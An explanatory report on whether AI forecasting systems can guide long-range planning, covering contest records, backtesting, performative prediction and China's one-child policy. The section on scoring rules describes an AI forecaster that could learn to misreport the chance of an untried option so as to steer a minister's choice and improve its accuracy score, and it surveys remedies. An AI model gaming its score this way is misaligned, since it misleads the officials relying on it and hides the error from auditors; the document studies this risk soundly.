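| Dutch pension age | About five years for the life-expectancy forecast, and over 45 for a worker who starts at 20 |
| Railway to the growing town | Ten years to build, then fifty in use |
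| Nuclear power station | Often ten years or more to plan and build, then about sixty in use |

AI's biggest advantage in contests is how much it can read, which helps more with near-term questions than distant ones. De Neufville describes Preseen's system working through Amharic election results in Ethiopian government files for one question and watching Vatican newsletters for the pope's travel plans for another. He writes that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Evidence about next month's events often already exists somewhere, but evidence about a town in 2045 mostly doesn't exist yet. Historical base rates, such as how often fast-growing towns keep growing, are still useful at long range, and AI systems are good at gathering those too.

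Planning also needs conditional forecasts, and AI has been worse at these. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but still trailed the top superforecasters. A new benchmark should give a better measure within months. Because real policy decisions can't be rerun, the institute's researchers study cause and effect in Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

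### Forecasts that experts made for 25 years ahead

Human forecasters have at least one long-range record. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored judgements that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. To give long-range forecasting a fair chance, the study covered two subjects that change slowly, the spread of nuclear weapons and shifts in national borders. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on borders, where expertise gave no advantage at short range.

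This is more encouraging for planners than Tetlock's finding, in a 2005 book, that specialists barely outperformed random guessing. Population and energy demand also change slowly. But few countries acquired nuclear weapons in that period, so the evidence for the specialists' advantage comes from a small number of events.

No language-model forecaster has a record of this kind, because none is old enough for a twenty-year forecast to have come due. Planners can't rely on a stable human consensus either. Sarma and colleagues review surveys of AI researchers in which the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, in one year. A government that had built a thirty-year skills programme on the first survey's date would have had to rethink it almost immediately. Forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress since. Alexander gives an example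 from the summer of 2026, when top forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, that year. AI did solve one.

### Testing a model on the past

Forecasters can avoid waiting decades for results by running a backtest, which asks a system to forecast 2025 as if it were 2005 and checks the answer today. This works tolerably well for the statistical machine learning that planning offices already use, because an analyst can remove the data after 2005 and retrain the model on the rest. Even then, statisticians may have revised the older figures since, and the analyst already knows which methods turned out well.

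With a language model the problem is much worse. Its training text runs almost to the present, so it may include the town's 2025 population. Even if it doesn't, it still covers the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and the rise of working from home, any of which would help the model guess. Telling the model to ignore this information doesn't remove it. Lee and colleagues describe how this spoiled several early studies that reported near-superforecaster performance. Some tested models on events that happened before their training data ended, so the models could recall the answers. In others, the models' web searches returned articles written after the event, and some samples were too small to support any conclusion.

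One group of researchers replaces live search with about 20,000 archived documents per question, all from before the question date. This keeps later information out of the search results, but the model may still have learned the outcome in training. Contests such as ForecastBench avoid both problems by asking only about events that have not happened yet, but researchers must wait for the outcomes before scoring the forecasts.

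A clean test can therefore use only events that happened after the model's training data ends. For the newest models, which forecast best, that period is often a year or less. Researchers could run a real long-range test by training a model only on text written before 2005 and questioning it about the following twenty years, but that model would be different from the one advising the ministry, and probably weaker.

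### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a ministry buys one of two AI systems. One picks the right side of a yes-or-no question 70% of the time and the other 60%. How many resolved forecasts would the ministry need to tell whether it bought the better one?

The usual standard is a test that the 60% forecaster passes by luck only 5% of the time and the 70% forecaster passes 80% of the time. The number of independent forecasts needed, n, is then:

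n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 142

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The ministry would ask for about 95 right answers out of 142. To distinguish 65% from 60%, it would need about 580 forecasts, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number required.

A contest can score forecasts on 142 questions in a season or two. A ministry that made 142 twenty-year forecasts in 2026 could not score them until 2046, when the railway would have been running for ten years. By then the ministry would have replaced the AI system, probably many times, so the scores would describe software that nobody used any more.

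The forecasts must also be independent, and long-range ones seldom are. If migration into the country falls, a forecaster who expected growth will be wrong about many towns at once. When the errors in n forecasts have an average correlation of r, the forecasts count as only n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, forecasts for 142 towns count as about nine, and adding more towns could never raise that above ten.

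The same limit applies to officials. Researchers can score their institutions' old forecasts, which have shown persistent biases, but an individual planner giving advice today has no better twenty-year record than an AI system.

### Who writes the questions

A contest measures skill only on the questions someone thought to ask. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) takes its questions from the site's community, and ForecastBench takes many of its questions from prediction markets, which Alexander says offer a small sample of general-interest questions. Markets have mostly avoided conditional questions because they must refund bets when the condition is not met and because sports gambling attracts more customers.

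Every contest question also needs a source that will settle it. If the operator counts passengers, its figures can settle "How many passengers will use the new station in 2040?" There is probably no source that can settle "Will people who relied on the old bus routes find it harder to see their families?" Contests therefore leave out questions like the second one, along with events that nobody has imagined. A system could rank first in every contest without being tested on the things that make a plan fail.

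The available results are also averages. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined about one million resolved questions from four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the platforms' crowd forecasts were generally well calibrated but systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects. The average would give little reassurance to a government planning for one of those subjects.

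Officials could write better questions themselves. Ezra Karger, who leads ForecastBench, told a conference that researchers should start from what policymakers care about, not from the academic literature (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). At the same event, Tetlock said experts seldom make forecasts that anyone can score because a prominent expert who commits to a number has more to lose than to gain. They prefer phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%, whereas an AI system will at least give a number every time.

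### What a short-range record is worth

A good forecasting record over three months is still some evidence of how accurate an AI system will be over twenty years. A system that can't beat guesswork on next quarter's events is unlikely to do better on those of the 2040s, so contests are a sound way to reject bad systems. The study of 25-year forecasts gives some further support, since accuracy lasted longer on the subject where experts had a short-range advantage. But the study compared only two subjects and used human forecasters.

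How much evidence it is depends on how quickly skill fades, which short contests barely measure. As an illustration, let skill mean a forecaster's advantage over a simple historical average, and suppose that it halves either every two years or every ten:

| Share of the starting advantage left after | 3 months | 3 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill halves every 2 years | 92% | 35% | 0.1% |
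| Skill halves every 10 years | 98% | 81% | 25% |

At three months the two forecasters look almost the same, too close to tell apart with a season of a hundred questions. At twenty years one is nearly useless, while the other still has a quarter of its advantage. So a top contest result is strong evidence that a system is useful for decisions whose results arrive within months, such as how much de-icing salt to order. The evidence is weaker at two or three years, and for a railway it shows little more than that the system is worth consulting alongside others.

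A three-year test would distinguish between them, however, and governments could start one now. A planning office could ask several AI systems, its own statisticians and an outside panel to forecast the town's births, new homes and commuter numbers in 2027, 2029 and 2031, and publish the forecasts before anyone knows the results. If the line took ten years to build, the first two sets of scores would arrive while the government could still change the number of stations or stop construction.

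## Theory: forecasts that change what they predict

A public test of rival forecasts for a town measures their accuracy cleanly only if the forecasts do not affect what happens there. If builders, families and ministers act on the published figures, the forecasts help produce the results they are scored against. Economists and sociologists worried about this long before machine learning existed, and researchers have since put their arguments in a mathematical form that applies to AI systems.

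### Forecasts that their subjects can read

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains his reasoning. A forecast that carries authority and reaches many people causes economic activity that changes the outcome. Astronomers don't have this problem, because their forecasts don't affect the paths of comets.

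Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there. Holmes can foresee this and get off at an earlier station, but Moriarty can foresee that too, and the reasoning never ends. If Holmes can read a forecast of his destination, he has a reason to go somewhere else.

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case, which he called the self-fulfilling prophecy. According to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), he meant a false belief that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes the belief true. His example was an invented bank that is sound until its depositors believe it will fail and rush to withdraw their money, which causes it to fail. The failure then makes the depositors who panicked first seem to have had the best judgement.

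Both kinds of forecast occur in hospitals. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, gives an example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will probably be readmitted soon after going home, staff may arrange extra care that prevents it. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Scoring these forecasts only on accuracy would count the helpful warning as a mistake and the harmful prediction as a success.

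### When a published forecast can still come true

Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, showed that a forecast can allow for its own effect. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody else sees them. Let x be a public forecast and R(x) the outcome after people have read it. The forecast is correct if R(x) = x, in which case x is called a fixed point of R.

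The proof can be shown on a square graph, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100%. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve R runs unbroken from the left edge of the square to the right edge and never leaves the square. It therefore starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

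Suppose a forecast of 60% for a candidate makes some of her supporters stay home, and she gets 56%. A forecast of 55% worries them into voting, and she gets 57%. If her vote share changes smoothly as the forecast moves from 55% to 60%, some forecast in that range will come true even after everyone has read it.

The argument has three limits that matter for planning. It shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it, and finding it requires knowing how people will react. There may be several correct forecasts. The argument also assumes that reactions change continuously with the forecast, whereas governments often act when a number crosses a threshold.

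Economists disagreed about how widely the result applies. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had found a more serious obstacle. In his model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved. This is a difficulty for AI forecasting, whose main attraction is how much data it can use.

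### A forecast of economic growth

Suppose firms invest more when they expect growth, so that growth in the coming year, in per cent, depends on the official forecast:

growth = 1 + 0.6 × forecast

Suppose a growth forecast of f percent produces actual growth of 1 + 0.6f percent. A correct forecast must then satisfy f = 1 + 0.6f, which gives f = 2.5. The finance ministry doesn't know the formula, so each year it retrains its model on the latest growth figure and publishes that figure as the new forecast. If it starts by forecasting 0.5%, growth turns out to be 1.3%. Forecasting 1.3% the next year produces growth of 1.78%, and forecasting 1.78% produces 2.07%. The forecasts approach 2.5%, and the remaining gap shrinks by 40% each year.

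A high forecast can also lower growth if the central bank responds by raising interest rates. The table compares four reactions to forecasts, and the correct forecast is 2.5% in each case.

| Growth that follows forecast f | First forecast | Growth in the next four rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.6f | 0.5 | 1.3, 1.78, 2.07, 2.24 | Climbs to 2.5 |
| 4 − 0.6f | 0.5 | 3.7, 1.78, 2.93, 2.24 | Swings around 2.5, then settles there |
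| 5.5 − 1.2f | 2.4 | 2.62, 2.36, 2.67, 2.29 | Swings more widely each time |
| −0.5 + 1.2f | 2.4 | 2.38, 2.36, 2.33, 2.29 | Drifts further away from 2.5 |

In the last two cases the ministry begins only a tenth of a point from the correct forecast, but retraining takes it further away. The multiplier is how much growth changes when the forecast changes by one point. Retraining settles if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, but not if it is below −1 or above 1. How strongly real economies react to optimistic official forecasts has to be estimated statistically, because it can't be derived from the formula.

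### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this reasoning from one published number to machine-learning models that make predictions about many people or places. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Here the source depends on the model. A model has adjustable settings, written θ, and D(θ) stands for the data that the world produces once people use the model with those settings. The performative risk is

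PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ is a measure of error, such as the squared gap between prediction and outcome. In words, it is the model's average error in the world that its own use has created. A model is performatively optimal if no other settings give a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has produced gives the same model back. In the growth example, 2.5% is the stable point.

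Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable point if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the settings change. For the error measure, γ is how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from their best values, and β is how strongly a change in the data can alter the direction in which retraining pushes the settings. For a squared error on a single number, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, the same limit as in the growth table. After k rounds, the remaining gap is at most (εβ ÷ γ)^k of the original gap. If εβ ÷ γ is 0.6, at most about 13% remains after four rounds.

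Four rounds take four years if the forecast covers one year. For a twenty-year population forecast, they would take eighty years, and the model would converge too late to be useful.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare releasing a new model after every piece of data with collecting more data before each release. Constant releases work well when people react weakly to the predictions, but when people react strongly, the model settles faster with fewer releases, each based on more data. The UAE's plan to analyse, test and update its strategies continuously is therefore better suited to forecasts that few people act on than to forecasts that drive investment.

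A stable model can still be a poor one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the model that helped produce them. An official could gather fresh data, train rival models, find none that did better on those data, and still miss a much better model whose use would have led to different outcomes.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024), an earlier paper by Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij, identifies another gap in the 2020 framework, which compares models with one another but leaves out the case in which nobody uses a model. The framework therefore can't define the effect of introducing a forecasting system. A government deciding whether to adopt one needs to compare outcomes with and without it.

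### The railway: two correct forecasts

In a simplified version of the earlier example, a railway affects growth in the town of 40,000 people at once. The population will grow by 3% a year with the line and 1% a year without it. The ministry will build the line only if forecast growth is at least 2% a year.

| Published forecast | Decision | Actual growth | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Build | 3% | Stays at 3% |
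| 2.2% | Build | 3% | Moves to 3% |
| 1.8% | Don't build | 1% | Moves to 1% |
| 1% | Don't build | 1% | Stays at 1% |

A forecast of 3% annual growth would come true exactly, and so would a forecast of 1%. Because both are equally accurate, the forecaster's choice between them determines how fast the town grows. After twenty years the town has about 72,000 people if the forecast was 3% and about 49,000 if it was 1%.

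The initial forecast matters as well. Two competent analysts could easily arrive at 2.2% and 1.8% because they treated one unusual year differently, but only the higher forecast leads to a railway. Retraining then makes the difference permanent and hides it, because each model ends up with a perfect record. The ministry would have no reason to suspect that the other forecast would have been just as accurate.

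This power comes from using an overall forecast as the trigger, not from AI, so an official with a spreadsheet would have it under the same rule. AI could make the situation more common, because a ministry that can afford a forecast for every town can also set a threshold for every town.

Under some decision rules, no forecast can be correct. Suppose a ministry wants to revive struggling places, so it builds a railway only if forecast growth is below 2%. If the forecast is 1%, the ministry builds the railway and growth is 3%. If the forecast is 3%, it doesn't build and growth is 1%. A model retrained on each result would alternate between forecasts of 1% and 3% forever. Perdomo and colleagues use the same pattern to show why a theory of retraining has to assume something about how people react to forecasts.

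Towns may also react before the ministry does. If a council knows the threshold is 2%, it can approve extra housing plots to raise its forecast, whether or not anyone will build on them. Perdomo and colleagues study similar behaviour among loan applicants, who change details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score from a bank. After such changes, the model's inputs no longer relate to outcomes as they did in the training data.

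### How strongly people react

These effects all depend on how much people respond to forecasts, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) uses three levels of a model's influence, taken from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. At the lowest, people merely use a model. At the next, using it changes what they do. At the highest, their behaviour makes the world resemble the model. The standard example of the highest level is the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell an asset at a set price. Traders' use of the formula brought market prices closer to the ones it gave.

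The paper claims that machine-learning systems in use reach at least the middle level. It also rejects the goal of finding a stable point, arguing that people's responses are a permanent condition of applied machine learning, so institutions must keep dealing with them rather than treat them as a technical problem with a solution. The railway case supports part of this argument, because both stable points there are perfect by the technical standard and the real disagreement is about what the town should become. The mathematics is still useful to an institution that keeps monitoring these responses, since it shows when retraining will settle and when it will make things worse.

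*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) studies prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a public probability. In April 2024, after a high inflation figure, the implied chance that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in June fell from about 50% to 19.4% in one day, and commentators and traders used the new probability as a reference point. Nechepurenko argues that such numbers coordinate people because everyone knows that everyone else has seen them. He also warns that the effects of public forecasts depend on context and are often overstated. Voters seem to react little, while donors, party officials and journalists react much more.

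That pattern suggests that planning forecasts could have strong effects, because their main readers are a few officials, ministers and developers with the power to act. Nechepurenko also expects lasting signals to matter more than brief ones. On the betting site Polymarket, Donald Trump's price rose by about 11 cents after the June 2024 presidential debate, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its starting level. An official forecast that stays in force for a year has much longer to influence decisions. British road building offers a more direct test of the effects of such forecasts than elections do.

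### Calibrated and useless

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) has mixed implications for whether good calibration would protect the railway ministry. It shows that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react, even if their behaviour changes abruptly at a threshold. Where no single number is correct, the method chooses at random among several.

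The guarantee requires many scored outcomes. For the simplest kind of calibration, Perdomo's formulas ensure an error below five percentage points, with 95% confidence, after roughly 25,000 outcomes. A real forecaster would probably need far fewer, but a health service collects outcomes faster than a ministry that builds a few railways per decade.

Such forecasts can still be worthless. Suppose the ministry that builds only where the forecast is below 2% applies its rule to hundreds of identical towns. The forecaster randomly gives half of them a forecast of 2% and the other half slightly less. The towns with the 2% forecast get no railway and grow by 1%, while the others get one and grow by 3%. Average growth is 2%, as forecast, but no town grows by close to 2%, and the forecasts explain none of the variation between towns.

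Perdomo's own example is an event whose chance is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches randomly between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of about 0.25, the same as someone who always forecasts 50%. A forecast of 0% would give the event a 1% chance, and a forecast of 100% would give it a 99% chance, so either would score 0.01 on average.

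Perdomo concludes that when forecasts change what they predict, accuracy requires steering outcomes as well as predicting them. This is alarming for a government because a forecaster aiming only for accuracy would score the same whether a town was certain to prosper or certain to fail. Perdomo notes that designers can instead choose an error measure that rewards a particular outcome, but then somebody has to state which outcome is better, which is a political choice.

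### Why a reward for accuracy can distort forecasts

Steering doesn't require such an extreme case. Adapting an example from Perdomo and colleagues, suppose the chance that a town outgrows its station is

chance = 45% + 0.3 × published forecast

A published forecast of 64.3% matches the real chance of the event and has an expected Brier score of 0.230. If the forecaster publishes 75% instead, the real chance rises only to 67.5%, so the forecast is 7.5 points too high. But the expected score improves to 0.225, because the event is now more likely and so easier to predict, and that gain outweighs the penalty for exaggerating.

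As the first section explained, the Brier score normally rewards honesty, but this holds only if the forecast has no effect on the event. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce performative risk: learning, which means fitting the world as it is, and steering, which means moving the world to a state that is easier to fit.

The effect can mislead a minister choosing between projects. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example with two options, which can be read as two projects. Project A has a 50% chance of success and project B a 25% chance, and the minister picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the minister picks A and the expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If the forecaster dishonestly reports 20% for A,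 the minister picks B and the expected score improves to 0.19.

The dishonest forecaster's figure for B is exactly right, and nobody checks the figure for A because A never goes ahead. Auditors who reviewed every completed project would find that the forecaster was well calibrated and would see no sign that the minister had been choosing the worse option.

An AI system could acquire this habit without anything like an intention. The risk comes from selecting systems by how accurate their forecasts were after people acted on them. A ministry would do this if it renewed the contract of whichever system scored best, and so would a training process that rewards a system over many rounds of advice and results. Ordinary retraining doesn't encourage the habit, because each round fits the model to data that already exist. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary accuracy score removes the incentive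 that such selection creates in general. Their proof doesn't establish how often a real system would find and exploit opportunities to improve its score this way.

Researchers have proposed several ways to remove the reward for steering:

- **Subtract the unavoidable noise.** The expected Brier score is the forecaster's own error, (p − f)², plus the uncertainty of the event, p × (1 − p), where p is the true chance and f the forecast. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the forecaster's own error. Both forecasters in the example would then score zero, so lying about A would bring no gain, though it would not bring a penalty either. Estimating the noise requires at least two results for each option taken.
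- **Give more weight to rare choices.** If the minister sometimes picks each project, a lie about A eventually meets a result. Multiplying each score by one over the probability of that choice stops the forecaster from benefiting by steering decisions away from A.
- **Reward the outcome.** The forecaster earns more when the minister's choice turns out well, plus an accuracy bonus too small to make a worse option worth recommending. The payment has to contain the government's goals in numbers, and anything left out of them counts for nothing.
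- **Make forecasters compete.** Boeken and colleagues cite a proposal by Rubi Hudson in which several forecasters play a zero-sum game, so that one can gain only what the others lose. Making the world easier to predict also helps the rivals, which cancels the advantage. This should work less well if the rivals are copies of the same model.
- **Change the training.** Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider an AI that earns rewards for accuracy while its predictions influence the world. Their change makes training treat the outcome as given, so that it adjusts the prediction towards the outcome but doesn't adjust it to move the outcome. This leads to predictions that come true once published. In the railway case, both 3% and 1% would still qualify.

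### Conditional forecasts

The main remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts instead of a single figure. For the town, the forecaster reports 3% growth with the line and 1% without it. Both forecasts can be right, and publishing them doesn't make either one wrong. The minister then decides whether the extra growth is worth the money, a decision the forecaster would otherwise make by choosing which true forecast to publish.

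Boeken and colleagues explain the idea with an epidemic. If the forecast is for many cases, the government orders distancing and few occur. If the forecast is for few cases, the government does nothing and many occur. The government's response therefore makes any forecast that doesn't specify the policy wrong. A forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whichever policy the government chooses.

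The proof concerns a forecast F, an action A and an outcome Y. If F can influence Y only by changing A, then the chance of Y given A does not depend on F, so a correct conditional forecast always exists. If F can also influence Y in another way, there are possible worlds in which no correct conditional forecast exists. Climate scientists make conditional forecasts when they project future temperatures for several levels of emissions.

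The condition is strict, and the paper acknowledges that it may be hard to justify in practice. People who read that an epidemic will be severe without restrictions may stay at home before the government orders anything. If developers read that the town will grow by 3% with a railway, they may buy land there before the minister decides, and some may build even if the line never comes. Forecasters can add those reactions to the conditions, for instance by giving separate figures for heavy and light private investment, but each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of forecasts, so four conditions require sixteen.

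Forecasters can also shorten the horizon so that people have little time to react, as in a study of COVID-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that Boeken and colleagues mention. Long-range planning can't use this solution. Contest questions also leave little time for reactions, so we can learn little from contest results about how a system behaves when its forecasts affect the outcome.

Conditional forecasts do not remove the incentive to steer decisions, either. The dishonest forecaster with projects A and B was already giving them. Governments therefore need both to ask conditional questions, so that a correct answer exists, and to pay or select forecasters in a way that doesn't reward wrong answers about options nobody tries.

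### Learning what a railway does

A conditional forecast is a claim about cause and effect, and past decisions are a poor guide to cause and effect. Governments tend to build railways where they already expect growth, so towns with railways would have grown faster even without them.

Suppose there are 100 towns, and a railway really adds one percentage point to annual growth everywhere.

| | 50 promising towns | 50 other towns |
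|---|---|---|
| Growth without a railway | 2% | 0.5% |
| Growth with a railway | 3% | 1.5% |
| Towns that received one | 40 | 10 |

The 50 towns with railways grew by an average of 2.7%, and the 50 without by 0.8%. A model that compares the two groups would estimate the effect of a railway at 1.9 points, almost twice the true effect of one point. Adding more towns of the same kind wouldn't help, because the error comes from how ministers chose which towns got railways. If the records show which towns looked promising, an analyst can compare towns that looked equally promising and recover the true effect. But if officials acted on a factory owner's private promise to expand, the reason for their choice may not appear in any dataset.

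Boeken and colleagues' main results assume that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, and their method for learning from data assumes that governments choose each option at least some of the time. Planning often breaks both assumptions. If ministers have never closed a national railway network or doubled the pension age, the data don't show what happens when they do, and an AI system can only extrapolate from smaller changes.

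Even if the analyst gets the past effect right, that effect may change once forecasts guide policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past data reflect the policies people lived under at the time, and may no longer hold when a policy changes and people adjust their behaviour. Economists call this the Lucas critique. The one-point effect of a railway comes from years when nobody knew where the next line would go. If the ministry announces that it will build wherever the forecast reaches a threshold, speculators can buy land in towns about to qualify and hold out for high prices, so new lines may bring fewer homes than the old ones did. Making an AI forecast the automatic trigger for spending is the kind of policy change Lucas had in mind.

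Governments can learn more by deliberately varying a policy. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's settings as a policy, such as a tax rate or a credit-score cutoff, and tries slightly different versions at the same time, for example by charging slightly different prices in different local markets. The differences in outcome show how strongly people react, and the method gives a range of uncertainty around the policy that retraining would settle on. It assumes the same limit on how strongly people react as the 2020 theorem, so it doesn't cover cases where retraining never settles.

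A ministry can vary fares or bus timetables like this, but it can't build a slightly smaller railway in every town. It could hold a lottery among towns that are about equally strong candidates and build the first lines in the winning towns. Comparing winners with losers would show the effect of the line, at least for towns near the threshold. But a minister would have to explain to the losing towns why a lottery decided, and the full results would take decades. A lottery is impossible for the largest and rarest commitments, such as moving the capital city or rebuilding the national grid, because there is only one of each. A conditional forecast for these commitments rests on an argument about causes that other people must be able to examine.

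## Case histories: three forecasts that became policy

In three famous cases, governments made large commitments based on forecasting models that few outsiders could examine. China set out to limit couples to one child after engineers projected its population a century ahead. New York closed fire companies after analysts calculated how much later the remaining engines would arrive. Britain roughly doubled its road programme based on traffic forecasts for 2025. None of the models used AI, but we can see what happened decades after officials acted on them, which is not yet possible for AI forecasting.

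### China: the one-child policy

#### The model

Song Jian was a missile engineer and a specialist in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system to a target by adjusting an input. In the late 1970s he and his colleagues applied control theory to human populations. The population's size and age structure corresponded to the missile's position, births per woman corresponded to the steering, and the target was a desirable total about a hundred years later.

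The calculation was routine arithmetic. It started with the number of people at each age. For each year, it subtracted deaths, made the survivors a year older, and added births at an assumed rate among women of childbearing age. Repeating this a hundred times projected the population a century ahead.

*From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026) describes six scenarios for China's population that Song and Li Guangyuan presented at a symposium in Chengdu in 1979. In the most alarming, women continued to have three children each, and the population grew from about 1 billion to more than 3 billion by 2050 and 4 billion by 2080. According to *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Feng and Cai, 2015), the group considered 700 million or less the best population for around 2080. To reach that level, fertility would have to fall to one child per couple by 1985,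 stay there for 20 to 40 years, and then rise slowly to the replacement level of about 2.1.

Small changes in assumed fertility produce huge changes in the result, because each generation multiplies the last. As a rough guide that ignores age structure, if fertility stays at F for four generations, or about a century, the newest generation is (F ÷ 2.1)⁴ times the size of the first:

| Births per woman, held for a century | Newest generation compared with the first |
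|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4.2 times as large |
| 2.7 | 2.7 times as large |
| 2.1 | The same size |
| 1.5 | About a quarter |
| 1.0 | About a twentieth |

By the end of the 1970s, fertility had already fallen to 2.7 or 2.8 births per woman, according to Whyte and colleagues. Using 2.7 instead of 3.0 would have made the projected newest generation about a third smaller. Fertility had also halved in ten years, so there was little reason to expect it to stay constant for a century. The 4 billion figure was calculated correctly for a hypothetical scenario, but China's leaders reacted to it as if it were a forecast.

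#### How it reached the leaders

UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes Song as a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser. Song also had computers when few Chinese social scientists did. Marketplace (2010), summarising the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh's research, says he "wowed" the audience at key meetings with computer projections. Guo and colleagues write that defence scientists had enormous prestige at the time, and that the social scientists at Chengdu could counter the numbers only with cautious, qualitative arguments.

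In February 1980 an editorial in the People's Daily called one child per couple the "only and best way" to relieve the coming peak in births, as the large generation of the 1960s reached childbearing age. In September the Communist Party's leadership published an open letter asking its members to comply. Parliament did not put the limit into a national population law until two decades later, so for most of the time this intrusive policy was in force, citizens had no national statute to hold officials to.

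#### What officials did, and what happened to births

Enforcement was often brutal. In 1983, according to Whyte and colleagues, China carried out 14.4 million abortions, 20.7 million sterilisations and 17.8 million insertions of intrauterine devices. Resistance in the countryside forced the government to compromise in 1984 and let many rural couples have a second child if their first was a girl. From 1991, a rule called the one-vote veto barred officials who missed their birth targets from promotion.

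Fertility did not respond as the engineers had planned. It fell briefly in 1980, rebounded, and fluctuated for most of the decade before dropping below replacement around 1990. It then kept falling long after the government wanted it to stop. The state allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021. But Guo and colleagues report that fertility had fallen to 1.0 by 2023 and that there were fewer than 8 million births in 2025, compared with nearly 24 million in 1990. The population has been shrinking since 2022.

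#### Did the projection cause the policy?

Greenhalgh gives the projections a central role in *Just One Child*. Her publisher's summary says that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" population policy and treated people like missiles. Her earlier article, *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), argues that Song boldly and arbitrarily adapted the work of the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* predicted disaster from unchecked expansion, and persuaded the leaders that his solution was the only way out.

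The timing is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. Whyte and colleagues point out that leaders were considering a one-child limit in 1978, before Song's group produced its projections, because they wanted income per person to grow faster. Yi Fuxian, a scientist who led a long campaign against the policy, writes in the Taipei Times (2026) that Vice Premier Chen Muhua proposed it in 1979 with Deng Xiaoping's support. He says the leaders decided to go ahead the following year, after Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan warned of 4.26 billion people by 2080. Liang Zhongtang, who argued against the limit at Chengdu, has said that Greenhalgh gives Song's group too much weight.

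Whyte and colleagues concede that the record of the decision is still unclear. The evidence fits the more limited claim that the leaders already wanted fewer births and the projections made them act faster, more strictly and with less doubt. On that reading, the leaders made the decision themselves and used the model to settle an argument, which is easier to do with a computer projection than with a demographer's opinion.

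#### Did the policy cause the fall in births?

Whyte and colleagues find that at least 70% of the fall in fertility since 1970 came before the policy began. Chen and Huang similarly report in *The power of the government* that fertility fell from 5.7 births per woman in 1969 to 2.7 in 1978. The government had been running a campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which pressed people to marry late, space their children and have no more than two or three. This campaign also relied on coercion. Chen and Huang attribute about half of the 1970s decline to it, while a 2026 study that Guo and colleagues cite puts the share at around 30%.

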